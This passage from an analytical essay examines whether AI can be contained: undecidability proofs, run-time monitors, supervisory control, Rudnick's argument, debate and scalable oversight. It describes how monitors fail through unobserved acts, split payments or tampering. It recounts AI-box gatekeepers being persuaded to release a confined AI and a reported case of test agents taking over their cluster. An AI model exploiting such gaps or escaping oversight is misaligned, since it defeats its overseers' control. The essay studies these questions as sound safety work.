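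A controller doesn't have time to predict an AI's behaviour by reproducing it on a slower computer. At a thousandth of the AI's speed, the computer would take nearly 17 minutes to reproduce one second of behaviour and more than two and a half years to reproduce a day. The forecast would be perfect but would arrive long after the event, which is no use if the event cannot be undone. A computer as fast as the AI's would only keep pace, so the controller would need a faster one to predict the AI's behaviour in advance.

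No method of prediction can avoid the delay for every program. Suppose a predictor could always tell, in far fewer than *T* steps, whether a program will print "yes" or "no" by its *T*th step. Someone could then write a program that runs the predictor on its own code and prints the opposite of the forecast. This program would finish before step *T*, and the forecast would be wrong. So any predictor that is right about every program must sometimes take roughly as long as the program does. This argument is the core of the time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965. It differs from the undecidability results that some authors use to argue that containment requires simulation, because one can always answer a question with a time limit by running the program until the limit.

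The theorem is about the worst case, and many particular programs have shortcuts. A program that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to a million performs a million additions, but the formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2 gives the result with one multiplication and one division. Predicting some features of a system also often takes much less computation than predicting all of it. An insurer can estimate next year's road accidents without knowing where any customer will drive. But such forecasts rely on regularities, and customers who set out to ruin the insurer would soon disrupt them. It is uncertain whether a modest program could predict the relevant features of a superintelligence that tries to be unpredictable, and there is no strong reason to count on it.

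A controller can bound an outcome without predicting it. Suppose the bank lets an AI make payments but wants to keep the total at or below £1,000 a day. Every request goes through a gate, a simple program that adds the amount to the day's running total and refuses the payment if the result would exceed the limit. The gate performs one addition and one comparison per request, however much computation the AI used to choose the amount, and it doesn't need to predict the next request.

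The gate works only if all money leaves through it and nobody but the bank can change its program or running total. It also limits only what it measures, so to rule out harmful payments as well as large ones, the bank would have to predict what each recipient will do with the money, which would mean predicting much of the world after all.

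## Undecidability, paradox and what a monitor can enforce

The payment gate keeps a day's spending within its limit without predicting any requests, but to prevent harm, a controller might have to predict whether a system will hurt someone before letting it run. No program can make that prediction correctly in every case, which is a theorem with a short proof. Whether containment requires such a prediction depends on what the controller has to achieve.

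### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The halting problem is to tell, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. A program that counts down from ten stops, while one that keeps adding 1 to a positive number until the result is negative never does. Turing proved in 1936 that the halting problem is undecidable, which means that no single program can give the right yes-or-no answer in every case.

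In its modern form, the proof starts with the assumption that a program called Halt always gives the right answer. Another program, Contrary, could then take the text of any program and use Halt to check whether that program stops when run on its own text. Contrary loops forever if the answer is that the program stops, and stops if the answer is that it runs forever. When Contrary is run on its own text, it does the opposite of whatever Halt answers, so Halt is wrong at least once, which contradicts the assumption.

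The time hierarchy theorem uses the same trick. The halting problem, however, has no time limit, so running a program can show that it stops but not that it runs forever, since a program still running after a century may stop the next day.

Henry Gordon Rice generalised the result in 1953. By Rice's theorem, every property of what programs compute, meaning the relation between their inputs and outputs, is undecidable unless all programs have the property or none do. One example is whether a program ever prints the letter X. For any program *T* and input *I*, one can write a program that runs *T* on *I* without printing anything and then prints an X. It prints the X only if *T* halts, so anyone who could always tell whether a program prints an X could solve the halting problem. The theorem doesn't cover other properties of programs, and some of these are easy to decide, such as whether a program's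 text is longer than a thousand lines or whether it stops within a hundred steps.

### The proof about harm

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) applied this reasoning to AI. They published a revised version under the same title in the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research in 2021. Haider relies on this proof.

They treat a superintelligent machine as a program *R* that receives an input *D*, the state of the world, and acts on the world according to its output. The controller consists of two functions. Harm(*R*, *D*) returns TRUE if running *R* on *D* would harm people, and FALSE otherwise. Control(*R*, *D*) calls Harm, disables *R* if the result is TRUE and lets it run if the result is FALSE. Alfonseca and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that someone can state precisely, in a programming language, what keeping people from harm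 involves. The proof therefore does not depend on the vagueness of the word "harm". It runs as follows:

1. Take any program *T* and any input *I*. While *T* is computing, it has no contact with the outside world and cannot hurt anyone.
2. Write a program HaltHarm(*T*, *I*) with two lines. The first runs *T* on *I*. The second runs HarmHumans(), an explicit operation that harms people and takes a finite time.
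3. If *T* halts on *I*, HaltHarm reaches its second line and harms people. If *T* runs forever, HaltHarm never gets there and harms nobody.
4. Harm(HaltHarm, (*T*, *I*)) is therefore TRUE exactly when *T* halts on *I*.
5. A program that always computed Harm correctly would solve the halting problem, so no such program exists.

To extend this argument from programs in general to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues also assume that *R* can carry out any program on any input and that its language includes HarmHumans(). A superintelligence could then run HaltHarm for any *T*. They conclude that the containment problem is incomputable, meaning no single algorithm solves every instance.

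The two versions have the same title but describe this conclusion differently. The 2016 abstract mentions the major proposals for containing a superintelligence, then calls "such containment" impossible in principle. The 2021 version calls "total containment" impossible and adds the word "total" to the heading above the proof. After the proof, it also says that approximate solutions may still be available, with an error rate that can be made as small as one likes but never zero.

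### What the proof asks of the controller

The controller in the proof has to do much more than ensure that nobody comes to harm, though the proof seems to be about sufficient control because that is the only outcome it concerns.

The monitor has to judge every possible program. In terms of the four parameters, the class *B* contains everything a computer could do, the period *T* is unlimited and the tolerated probability of failure *ε* is zero. HaltHarm is impossible to judge in general only because its first line may be any program, including ones that nobody would have a reason to write.

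The controller also has to give its verdict before the program starts. Alfonseca and colleagues reason that finding out whether *R* is harmful must not itself harm anyone, so Harm has to simulate *R* in isolation and predict the consequences. The guard at the vault has a much easier job, because he can wait until the trader tries the door instead of predicting that morning whether she will.

Finally, the controller must never stop a harmless program. Alfonseca and colleagues define a machine as containable if some strategy blocks it when there is reason to predict harm and "allows it otherwise". Without those last words the problem would be trivial, since a controller that blocks everything prevents all harm. A less drastic controller could approve only programs that come with a proof of safety, after checking the proof. It would never approve a harmful program, but it would refuse many harmless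 ones. The theorem rules out only a controller that makes neither kind of mistake. The small error rate that Alfonseca and colleagues concede could therefore consist entirely of refusals of harmless programs.

Such refusals matter if they affect nearly every system worth having. Alfonseca and colleagues note that a containment method that makes the AI useless defeats the purpose of building it. But then the argument is about how much usefulness is lost to containment, which can't be estimated from computability theory alone.

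Together, these requirements bring the task close to full control. The controller has to decide correctly whether a system may act at all, for every conceivable system in every situation.

### Particular programs and restricted machines

The paper attracted a lot of press coverage, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge replied with *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). The response emphasises that Rice's theorem is about arbitrary programs, whereas engineers judge particular ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes, for example, is easy to judge. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Engineers can also write code with verification in mind.

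Alfonseca and colleagues use "busy beavers" to illustrate how difficult even tiny programs can be. A busy beaver is a Turing machine, the idealised computer of Turing's proof, that starts on a blank tape and leaves the most symbols on it of any machine that has the same number of internal states and eventually halts. No general procedure can recognise busy beavers, and when the paper appeared nobody had settled the case of five states. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, proved that a machine found in 1989, which halts after 47,176,870 steps, is a five-state busy beaver. People had solved a particular case of an undecidable problem, as CSER would expect, but the proof came 35 years after the machine was found, even though it has only five states.

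Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated the point about particular programs, which is why they assume that a superintelligence can run any program. CSER responds that designers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines. It also doubts that a system that ran arbitrary programs should be called superintelligent, since the problems people want to solve are not arbitrary. Alfonseca and colleagues do not think restricting the machine would solve the problem. They say that formal verification, the mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, works only for narrow classes of programs and inputs, whereas a superintelligence would use a language able to express any program and would take the state of the world as input.

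The point about the language is weak, because the program that prints "I am not dangerous" may use the same language. The point about usefulness is stronger, because people want AI systems that write and run new software, and a system with that freedom can run more or less any program it comes up with. CSER has shown that designers could avoid the assumption, but not that they will want to. It also concedes that complex programs may be unpredictable in practice and have unintended consequences, even where no theorem rules out prediction.

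Another objection questions the assumption about harm rather than the one about computing. Suppose that the only way to hurt people were to press a certain red button. No general procedure could tell whether a computer with access to the button will ever press it, but an engineer could leave the computer unconnected to the button, or fit a device that cuts its power when it is about to press. A computer that can run any program can manipulate symbols, but this endangers people only through some connection with the world. Alfonseca and colleagues assume such a connection when they put HarmHumans() into the language of *R*, and their proof does not rule out a guard on it. In practice there are many connections, and people may not find them all.

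In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Fox (2024) doubts that Rice's theorem applies to containment. He calls a trait of machines semantic if any two machines that compute the same function either both have it or both lack it. All other traits are syntactic, and Rice's theorem does not cover them. Fox defines a contained machine as one that leaks no dangerous information, either in its output or while it runs. Such a machine could be modified to write a secret on its tape and then erase it. It would still compute the same function, but anyone watching the tape could read the secret. Fox therefore suspects that containment is syntactic, and whether it is decidable remains open.

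A trait can lie outside Rice's theorem and still be undecidable. For example, the theorem does not cover whether a program ever executes its fortieth line, because that concerns how the program works and not what it computes, but no program can decide this in every case. The HaltHarm construction does not need Rice's theorem either, and it would probably work for Fox's definition. The machine would run *T* in a code that never spells out the secret, then write the secret on the tape. Fox expects containment to be undecidable because in three of five experiments, Eliezer Yudkowsky, playing a confined AI, talked his human gatekeeper into releasing him. Those results are a reason to worry about gatekeepers, but they have little to do with whether a program could decide which machines are contained.

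Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept the undecidability result for arbitrary AI systems and propose to build only systems that are certain to halt. An ordinary neural network with a fixed number of layers performs a fixed amount of computation, so it always finishes. If its input has *L* bits, one can in principle test all 2ᴸ inputs and check each output with a "judge function" that accepts or rejects it. Whether the network always behaves acceptably is then decidable, though testing every input would be hopelessly slow. A text of 100 characters at eight bits each allows 2⁸⁰⁰ inputs, a number with 241 digits.

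Melo and colleagues therefore prefer a filter. The judge function examines the network's output, and if it rejects that output, the system gives a harmless stock answer instead. Nobody has to test the other inputs. The guarantee can fail when the network runs in a loop, as in an AI agent that keeps acting until it decides it has finished. The loop may never end, so there may be no final output to judge. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the system into a final state after a set number of steps. They also suggest a reward that falls over time, but unlike a counter outside the system, this works only if the system actually pursues that reward, which alignment researchers cannot take for granted.

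They say clearly that halting does not make a system aligned. Their filter is only as good as its judge function, which they leave for others to write. The filter does show, however, that a controller can ensure that every output has a given property without predicting what the outputs will be.

### What a monitor can enforce

Their filter is a run-time monitor, a device or program that tracks a system's actions as they occur and can block them. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) gives the basic result on what such monitors can achieve. He considers a monitor that checks each step a program is about to take and terminates the program if the step would break a given policy. The monitor can use information about what the program has done so far, but not about what it would do later or might have done instead.

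The monitor must therefore be able to determine from each run of the program alone whether that run breaks the policy. It cannot allow a forbidden step that a later step might make up for, because the program might stop in between. Any violation must also be detectable after a finite number of steps, or the monitor could never intervene. Policies that meet these conditions are safety properties, which require that something bad never happens. More exactly, a policy is a safety property if every run that violates it has a finite beginning that no continuation can put right. Schneider proved that monitors of this kind can enforce only safety properties.

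One of his examples is the rule that a program must not send a message after reading a file. The monitor needs two states, "no file read yet" and "file read". It switches to the second when the program reads a file, and after that it terminates the program if it tries to send a message. This works regardless of how clever the program is or why it tries to send the message.

A monitor can enforce a limit on a program even when nobody can predict what the program will do. In 1742 Christian Goldbach conjectured that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, as 10 is the sum of 3 and 7. Computers have confirmed this up to four quintillion, but nobody has proved it. Suppose a program checks the even numbers one by one and tries to pay out 50,000 dollars if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Nobody knows whether it will ever attempt the payment. The bank sends all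 payments through a monitor that refuses any above 10,000 dollars. If the program finds such a number, the monitor compares 50,000 with 10,000 and blocks the payment. If there is no such number, the program searches forever and never attempts a payment.

Goldbach's conjecture may be settled one day, so the example shows only that a monitor can work while the answer is unknown. But we can replace the search with any program *T* and input *I*, and let the program pay 50,000 dollars once *T* has halted. This is HaltHarm, the family of programs that Alfonseca and colleagues use to prove that harm can't always be predicted, with the payment as the harmful operation. No program can tell in every case whether the payment will be attempted, but the same comparison blocks every attempt. It also leaves the harmless programs alone, because it intervenes only when a program attempts a forbidden payment.

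This is a general difference between checking a program in advance and watching it run. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) shows that an exact check in advance can enforce only decidable policies. A monitor can enforce all of these, since it can make the same check when the program loads, and it can also enforce some undecidable ones by waiting for the forbidden event. One such undecidable policy is that a program must never overwrite the part of a disk from which the computer starts. For a monitor to enforce a policy, the policy must be a safety property, and the monitor must also be able to decide at each step, in finite time, whether the run so far is acceptable.

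The distinction also applies to newer arguments. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* uses the halting problem and Gödel's incompleteness theorems to argue that sufficiently powerful AI will behave in irreducible and unpredictable ways. Even if this is right, unpredictability alone doesn't rule out an enforceable limit, because the payment limit holds for the program that pays when *T* halts, which is also unpredictable.

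### Good things that have to happen

Schneider's monitors cannot enforce liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens. In his example, a customer pays for a service. A monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything other than serving the customer after payment, but the seller can still stop and leave the customer waiting indefinitely. The seller has not definitely broken the rule at any moment, because the service might still come, so nothing triggers the monitor. Terminating the seller's program would not help the customer anyway.

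A deadline turns the requirement to provide a service into a safety property, but a monitor may still be unable to enforce it. If the service must arrive within an hour, the requirement is violated when the hour ends without it, and a monitor can't stop time from passing. If the limit is a thousand steps of the program instead, a monitor can enforce it by halting the program at step 999. This satisfies the requirement, even though the customer still doesn't receive the service.

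Many things people want from AI, such as finding a cure or keeping the lights on, have this form. A monitor can prevent an AI running a power grid from exceeding a certain voltage, but it cannot supply the electricity. Where stopping the AI is itself dangerous, another system, such as a safe fallback controller, needs to take over.

A monitor can, however, stop a program by itself. Hamlen and colleagues use eventual halting, a liveness property, as an example of a policy that no monitor can enforce. But the requirement that a program take no step later than ten seconds after a stop order is a safety property, and a monitor can enforce it by terminating the program. A monitor can also terminate every program after a fixed time, as the counter of Melo and colleagues does. This ensures that all programs halt, but it cuts off some that would have finished soon afterwards.

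Some requirements are neither safety nor liveness properties because they do not concern single runs. Whether a program leaks a secret depends on whether it would have behaved differently if the secret had been different, and a monitor observes only the run that takes place. The monitor can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as a ban on all messages after a file has been read. Hamlen and colleagues also describe rewriting the program before it runs. To hide the existence of a file, one can change the program so that every list of files it requests leaves that file out, without having to find out whether the original program would have reacted to the file.

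### Conditions on the monitor

Even for a safety property, a monitor works only if it observes every relevant act, it can block any such act in time, and the system cannot alter the monitor.

Seeing every relevant act is often the hardest requirement for a monitor to meet. The rule about sending messages holds only if the monitor's definition of "send" covers every way of sending one, and Schneider warns that some of these may lie deep inside the system. Similarly, five payments of 10,000 dollars can get past a limit on single payments, so the monitor needs a running total, like the payment gate's, across all the accounts the program can use. Schneider's theorem does not guarantee that a monitor has this coverage. An intelligent adversary will look for an unlisted way to send a message or a flaw that lets it rewrite the monitor's rules.

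The need to block an act in time has a precise form in the theory of supervisory control, which Peter Ramadge and W. Murray Wonham developed in the 1980s. They divide events into those that a supervisor can block and those that it cannot. Let *L* be the set of event sequences that the system can produce, and *K* the set of acceptable ones, where every beginning of an acceptable sequence is also acceptable. A supervisor can keep the system within *K* without blocking anything acceptable only if the following holds:

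for every sequence *s* in *K* and every unblockable event *u*, if *su* is in *L*, then *su* is in *K*

Here *su* is the sequence *s* followed by *u*. In other words, no unblockable event may turn an acceptable history into an unacceptable one.

Suppose an AI can send letters for a firm that wants to keep a secret from a competitor. Once a letter is in the post, nobody can prevent its delivery. The history "secret posted" must therefore count as unacceptable even before the letter arrives, and the supervisor has to check letters before they leave the building. Ramadge and Wonham proved that there is always a largest part of *K* that satisfies the condition, so a supervisor that intervenes early enough can permit as much as possible without risking a breach. That part is sometimes empty, in which case the only safe course is not to start the system.

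In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), Basin, Jugé and colleagues add a similar distinction to Schneider's theory. A monitor can enforce a rule that nobody may log in for at least three time units after a failure, because it can block logins, although it can block neither the failure nor the passing of time. It cannot enforce a rule that the system must fulfil every request within three time units, even though this is also a safety property, because the breach occurs when time runs out, which the monitor cannot prevent. Basin and colleagues also show that a program can decide whether a monitor could enforce a policy, provided the policy is simple enough for a machine with finite memory to recognise. For a richer class of policies, the question is undecidable.

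### Harm that is not a labelled operation

All these results require an act that the monitor can recognise, but real harm is seldom a single, labelled operation. Suppose an AI asks to send a software file to a hospital. Sending the file harms nobody, but running it might, depending on what the software does. The software might be HaltHarm, with a long search in its first line. To block exactly the harmful files, a monitor would have to compute Harm, so the undecidability now applies to what the AI sends rather than to the AI itself. If the AI sends advice instead of software, the monitor would have to predict how a person will react, and nobody has a program that describes the person.

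One remedy is to forbid more than necessary, for example all software from the AI, and accept the loss of useful files. Another is to place a monitor where the harm would take a recognisable form. The hospital may be unable to judge the software, but an infusion pump with a fixed dose range will not deliver an overdose, whatever program requests it. This works for harms that have to pass through a few known devices, but not for a campaign of persuasion or a gradual loss of skills, where no single act causes the harm.

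This rejoinder is stronger than the theorem it defends, but it is a different argument. In HaltHarm, the act is plainly harmful, but nobody can predict the computation that precedes it. With the advice, the computation may be short and certain to halt, yet nobody can tell whether the act is harmful. That difficulty would remain even if every program were decidable, because people have limited knowledge of consequences and lack a definition of harm that a machine could apply. Alfonseca and colleagues assume at the start that such a definition exists.

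### Paradoxical orders and Löb's theorem

In a shorter argument against control, Yampolskiy imagines giving the order "Disobey!" to an AI that follows orders literally. If the AI obeys, it has to disobey, and if it disobeys, it does what it was ordered to do. He argues that it fails to follow the order either way, so complete control by orders is impossible.

The paradox does refute full control by verbal command, because no system can carry out every order that someone can phrase, but it does not rule out a stop command. No behaviour counts as carrying out "Disobey!", because the order is defined in terms of its own violation. "Stop within ten seconds" is carried out by any behaviour that leaves the machine off ten seconds later. A controller with a short list of orders needs to check only that the system can carry out each one and that no two conflict. An operator might still create a conflict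 by saying "Ignore my next order to stop." The designers can prevent this by giving the stop order priority over all others, and a separate switch that takes no other orders does so automatically.

Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, limits what a formal system can prove about its own proofs. Let *S* be a consistent system that includes ordinary arithmetic. If *S* can prove "if *S* proves *P*, then *P* is true", then *S* can prove *P*. If *S* could prove such a statement for every *P*, it could therefore prove everything, including that 0 equals 1. So *S* cannot prove that all its proofs are reliable.

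Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff explained in 2013 why this may be a problem for an AI that builds its own successors. Suppose the AI builds a successor only if it can prove that the successor's actions will be safe, and the successor acts only after proving in *S* that the action is safe. The AI cannot foresee each action, so it has to prove in general that whatever *S* proves safe is safe. If the AI also reasons in *S*, Löb's theorem prevents it from proving this. It can give the successor a weaker system than its own, but then each generation can prove less than the last.

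A stop switch outside the AI avoids the problem, because people can cut the AI's power without trusting its proofs. Löb's theorem matters more if the AI itself carries out the stop command and repeatedly rewrites itself, since every new version must then preserve the command. Even so, a verifier could check each new version for this one feature, for example by confirming that the code that handles the command is unchanged and that no other code can write to it or bypass it. This does not require a proof that everything the new version will ever prove is true. Whether people or simpler programs could carry out the check on a system much more capable than themselves depends on their abilities, not on Löb's theorem.

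## Whether a less intelligent agent can limit a more intelligent one

The people who build monitors or check a stop command may be far less intelligent than the AI they want to limit. Some writers think this is enough to make the attempt fail. Their claim is stronger than the arguments about predicting or emulating everything a system does. If it is true, people cannot limit a superintelligence in any way that matters, so sufficient control is impossible as well as full control.

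### Rudnick's argument

Rudnick (2019), in *On the Logical Impossibility of Solving the Control Problem*, sets out the claim step by step. He argues that there is no possible world, however different from ours, in which humans control a superintelligence. In slightly simplified form, his argument is:

1. A superintelligence is by its nature more intelligent than every human.
2. Let *x* be a superintelligence.
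3. Anyone who solves the control problem can limit what *x* does in some way.
4. So if humans solve it, at least one human can limit what *x* does.
5. Anyone who limits what *x* does is at least as intelligent as *x*.
6. Suppose humans have solved the problem. Then some human has limited what *x* does.
7. By premise 5, that human is at least as intelligent as *x*.
8. By premise 1, *x* is then not a superintelligence.
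9. This contradicts step 2.
10. So humans cannot solve the control problem.

Premise 3 includes the words "in some way", so this argument is about a very modest kind of sufficient control. A single limit on one type of act would count as a solution.

The conclusion follows from premises 1 and 5, which together imply that no human can limit a superintelligence. The remaining steps only spell this out. Premise 1 is true more or less by definition, since a machine that some human outperformed would not be a superintelligence. But the definition doesn't settle how much intelligence it takes to limit a superintelligence, so the argument is only as strong as the independent reasons for premise 5. Because Rudnick claims that control is logically impossible, a single coherent story in which a less intelligent agent limits a superintelligence would refute him, even if the story is unlikely.

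### The ant and the fungus

One of the difficult cases Rudnick himself raises is the fungus *Ophiocordyceps*, which infects ants and makes them bite into a leaf high in a tree, where it grows out of their bodies and spreads to other ants. Researchers found the fungus in the ants' muscles but not in their brains, so it seems to move the ant's body without changing what the ant wants. The fungus has no mind, but in Bostrom's terms it exercises capability control over the ant.

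Rudnick accepts that the fungus refutes the general rule that a less intelligent agent can never limit a more intelligent one. Premise 5 therefore covers only superintelligences, which excludes ants. But since there are no superintelligences to study, nothing anyone can observe could refute the restricted premise. Rudnick also has to explain why intelligence should become decisive at some level if it doesn't protect an ant from a fungus. He admits that the answer is probably unknown, but suggests that there may be a threshold, just as consciousness seems to appear only in creatures with enough brain power.

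His evidence is two of the experiments in which Yudkowsky played a confined AI. In both, the gatekeeper released him despite a ten-dollar reward for refusing. If a human can sometimes talk his way out, a superintelligence could presumably do so more often. This is a good reason not to rely on a person who talks to the AI and can release it, but a much weaker reason to distrust limits that involve nobody the AI could persuade, such as the fungus.

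The fungus's method, however, came from natural selection over a vast number of infections rather than from design. Each failure harmed only the fungus that failed, and the ants could not study their parasite and plan a defence. People who want to limit a superintelligence will have few attempts, one failure may be final, and the AI can examine whatever they build. So the fungus shows that a limit can work without being intelligent, but people would still need enough intelligence to find such a limit.

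### Significant control

Two other cases are harder for Rudnick to exclude because they do involve superintelligences. In one, people give an AI a goal while it is only as intelligent as they are, and the AI improves its own code until it is superintelligent. Yudkowsky and Bostrom expect such an AI to preserve its goal, because any change would look like a loss by the standards of its current goal. They compare it to Gandhi, who did not want to kill anyone and so would have refused to press a button that made him want to. In the other case, a superintelligence agrees to a limit. Rudnick imagines a human mind that runs on a very fast computer and agrees to a request not to harm humans. He thinks this is about as likely as a person obeying an ant, but concedes that it is logically possible.

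If either case counts as control, premise 5 is false. Rudnick responds by adding "significantly" to premises 3 and 5. A limitation is significant if it would not exist without human intervention and lasts as long as the superintelligence does.

Requiring intervention excludes limits such as the speed of light. A superintelligence on Earth can never affect places that light from Earth cannot reach, but nobody would call this human control. It also excludes giving an AI a goal it would pursue anyway, such as acquiring resources. This is reasonable, and Chin and colleagues exclude foregone conclusions from control for the same reason.

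The requirement that the limit last excludes early goals and consent. An AI can withdraw its consent at any time, and it keeps an early goal only as long as it wants to. Rudnick adds that a cosmic ray might flip a bit in the AI's memory and change its goal, just as brain damage might have changed Gandhi's moral judgement. Since people cannot know that such a limit will last, he concludes that it is insignificant.

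Under this repair, a limit must hold for the system's whole life. This does not turn sufficient control into full control, because a lasting limit on one sort of act would still be significant. But if the mere possibility of a flipped bit disqualifies a limit, the limit must also have no chance of failing. One with a 99.9 per cent chance of holding for a thousand years would not count. The repaired argument thus applies only to sufficient control that is both permanent and guaranteed.

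By that standard, the controller's intelligence hardly matters. Rudnick leaves open the possibility that a "super-superintelligence" could limit an ordinary superintelligence, but cosmic rays would also strike whatever it built, so if a remote possibility of failure disqualifies human limits, it disqualifies anyone's. Early goals and consent might qualify if a high probability of success is enough, but Rudnick does not estimate how often they would fail.

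A missing actuator is a better test of the repaired premise. An actuator is a part through which a computer acts on the world, such as a motor, a valve or a network connection. Suppose engineers build a superintelligence with no actuators and no output of any kind. The engineers imposed this limit, since people who wanted no limits would have connected the machine to something. If nobody ever adds a connection, the limit lasts as long as the machine does. Leaving out a part also takes no great intelligence. The machine would be useless, but the scenario is coherent, so control is logically possible even in the significant sense.

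Engineers could also meet the requirement by shortening the time the machine can run. If its battery lasts an hour and no copy exists elsewhere, the limit only has to hold for an hour.

Rudnick would probably answer that a useful machine must communicate with people, and that it will persuade them to give it whatever it lacks. He makes this point about an AI at the bottom of the ocean with only a text terminal. This is a serious practical objection, but it rests on human weakness rather than logic, and its strength depends on what a persuaded person can do. Each of Yudkowsky's gatekeepers could release him alone, but if release required two keys held by different guards, the AI would have to reach and persuade both.

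### Chess on unequal terms

Rudnick also supports premise 5 with an analogy. No human can beat AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go, in a fair game of chess. A human might win with days for each move against AlphaZero's minutes, or with help from a stronger computer, but Rudnick regards both as cheating. He argues that the only rules in a struggle over control are the laws of physics. Neither side can break them, so he concludes that the struggle is fair and the more intelligent side wins.

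But the two players in a fair game of chess also start with the same pieces and the same amount of time. The laws of physics do not ensure this kind of equality. A prisoner and a guard are subject to the same physics, but only the prisoner is locked in. The builders of an AI choose its hardware and connections, can prepare for years before they switch it on, and are free to do everything that Rudnick calls cheating.

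Odds games, in which the stronger player starts at a disadvantage, show how much this can matter. Chess players measure strength by Elo ratings. If one player's rating is *D* points below the other's, the weaker player's expected score per game is

1 / (1 + 10^(*D*/400))

where a win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. A gap of 400 points gives an expected score of 1/11, or about 9 per cent, and a gap of 800 points gives about 1 per cent.

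In 2016 the American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura played four games against the chess program Komodo, starting each with an advantage such as an extra pawn or several free moves. He drew three and lost one. In 2020 the Australian grandmaster David Smerdon played six games in which Komodo started without a knight, and won 5–1. Ratings for humans and programs are not strictly comparable, but Komodo was probably at least 800 rating points stronger than Smerdon. On equal terms, he could have expected to score about 0.06 out of 6.

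The handicap has to grow with the stronger player's skill, though. Programmers have since trained versions of another chess program, Leela Chess Zero, specifically for odds games, and these have beaten grandmasters in fast games despite starting without a knight. But no amount of skill can overcome some handicaps. A player with only a king left can never give checkmate, so the opponent may blunder into a draw but can lose only by resigning. Yudkowsky's gatekeepers did roughly that when they agreed to let the AI out.

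A chess program that starts without a knight can't put it back on the board, but an AI may find a way around its restrictions. Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, describe a case in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computer cluster that ran the test. OpenAI had set the terms of the test, but its safeguards failed to enforce them. Those agents were not superintelligent, and a superintelligence would probably find more gaps. Setting the rules therefore helps a supervisor only to the extent that its safeguards can enforce them.

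### Checking what a stronger mind has found

In some tasks, a less intelligent agent can catch a much more intelligent one's wrong answers because checking an answer is far easier than finding it. In 2020, researchers found the two prime factors of RSA-250, a 250-digit number. The work would have taken a single processor core about 2,700 years. Anyone can check the result on a laptop in a fraction of a second by multiplying the two factors. If a superintelligence gave the wrong factors, the same multiplication would reveal the error.

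Proof checkers extend this to mathematics in general. A formal proof spells out every step, so a simple program can confirm that each one follows from earlier ones by a permitted rule. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack equal spheres. After years of work, the referees were 99 per cent certain it was correct but could not certify all of it. Hales and his colleagues then wrote a formal version, which they finished in 2014, and computers checked every step. The programs could check the proof without understanding spheres, but writing it in a form they could process took the team more than a decade.

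Some true statements have no short proof that anyone knows of, but a checker can still test them by asking the right questions. Suppose a powerful prover claims to know the sum of

*g*(*x*, *y*) = 2*x* + *y* + 3*xy*

over the four cases in which *x* and *y* are each 0 or 1. The values are 0, 1, 2 and 6, so the true sum is 9, but the prover claims that it is 10. The checker proceeds as follows:

1. The checker asks for the sum over both values of *y*, as a formula in *x*. The true formula is 7*x* + 1. Its values at 0 and 1 add up to 9, which would expose the lie, so the prover sends 8*x* + 1, whose values add up to 10.
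2. The checker picks a random number for *x*, say 5. The prover's formula gives 41, while the true value is 36. The prover now has to defend 41.
3. The checker asks for *g*(5, *y*) as a formula in *y*. The true formula is 16*y* + 10, and its values at 0 and 1 add up to 36. To reach 41, the prover sends 21*y* + 10.
4. The checker picks a random number for *y*, say 3. The prover's formula gives 73. The checker works out *g*(5, 3) directly, gets 58 and rejects the claim.

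Each lie forces the prover to tell another, and the last one is about a number that the checker can calculate. The prover escapes detection only if a random number happens to fall where the true and false formulas agree. Two different straight lines meet at no more than one point, so if the checker chooses from a million numbers, the chance of this happening is at most one in a million per round. Greater intelligence doesn't help, because the prover has to send each formula before learning the next random number. The checker could add up the four cases itself if there were two variables, but 100 variables would give 2¹⁰⁰ cases, which the checker could replace with only 100 rounds.

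In 1990 Adi Shamir used this method to prove that IP = PSPACE, meaning that two classes of yes-or-no questions are the same. PSPACE contains the questions that a computer can answer with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. IP contains the questions for which a fast checker can verify the answer by questioning a prover, with a negligible risk of error. The theorem holds even if the prover has unlimited computing power, so the checker can verify these answers however much more capable the prover is.

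AI researchers have tried to use the same idea for questions that people judge. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that two AIs debate a question in front of a human judge. They showed that, with perfect play, a judge with limited computing power could get correct answers to any question in PSPACE. But the honest debater might need an impossible amount of computation to play perfectly. In 2023 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras described a form of debate in which the honest debater needs only a moderate amount of computation, even if the dishonest one uses vastly more. It works when someone could, in principle, break the answer down into steps that a person can judge. In practice, a dishonest debater may give a long argument with a flaw that the honest debater cannot locate, and researchers are still working on this problem.

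These methods can prevent a more intelligent AI from getting a false answer accepted. They work only if the question has an exact form, the AI cannot tamper with the checker or predict its random numbers, and people act only on answers that pass. Like run-time monitors, they cannot force a good thing to happen, so the AI can still refuse to answer. A correct answer may also be dangerous. For example, an AI could prove that a program meets its specification when the specification leaves out something people care about. No known protocol can check whether a business plan will be good for the public, because nobody can state that question precisely enough.

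### Overseers and escape artists

Most oversight of AI relies on judgement rather than proof. One proposal is for people to use an AI they trust to oversee a slightly stronger one, then use that one to oversee a stronger one still, and so on. This is the counterpart of Rudnick's chess player getting help from a computer. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) calls this nested scalable oversight and estimates how often it would work.

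Engels and colleagues had up to 14 language models play four games against one another. In each game, a "Guard" tries to maintain oversight and a "Houdini" tries to defeat it. They used the results to give every model an Elo rating in each role. They then compared these ratings with each model's general intelligence, measured roughly by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two answers is better.

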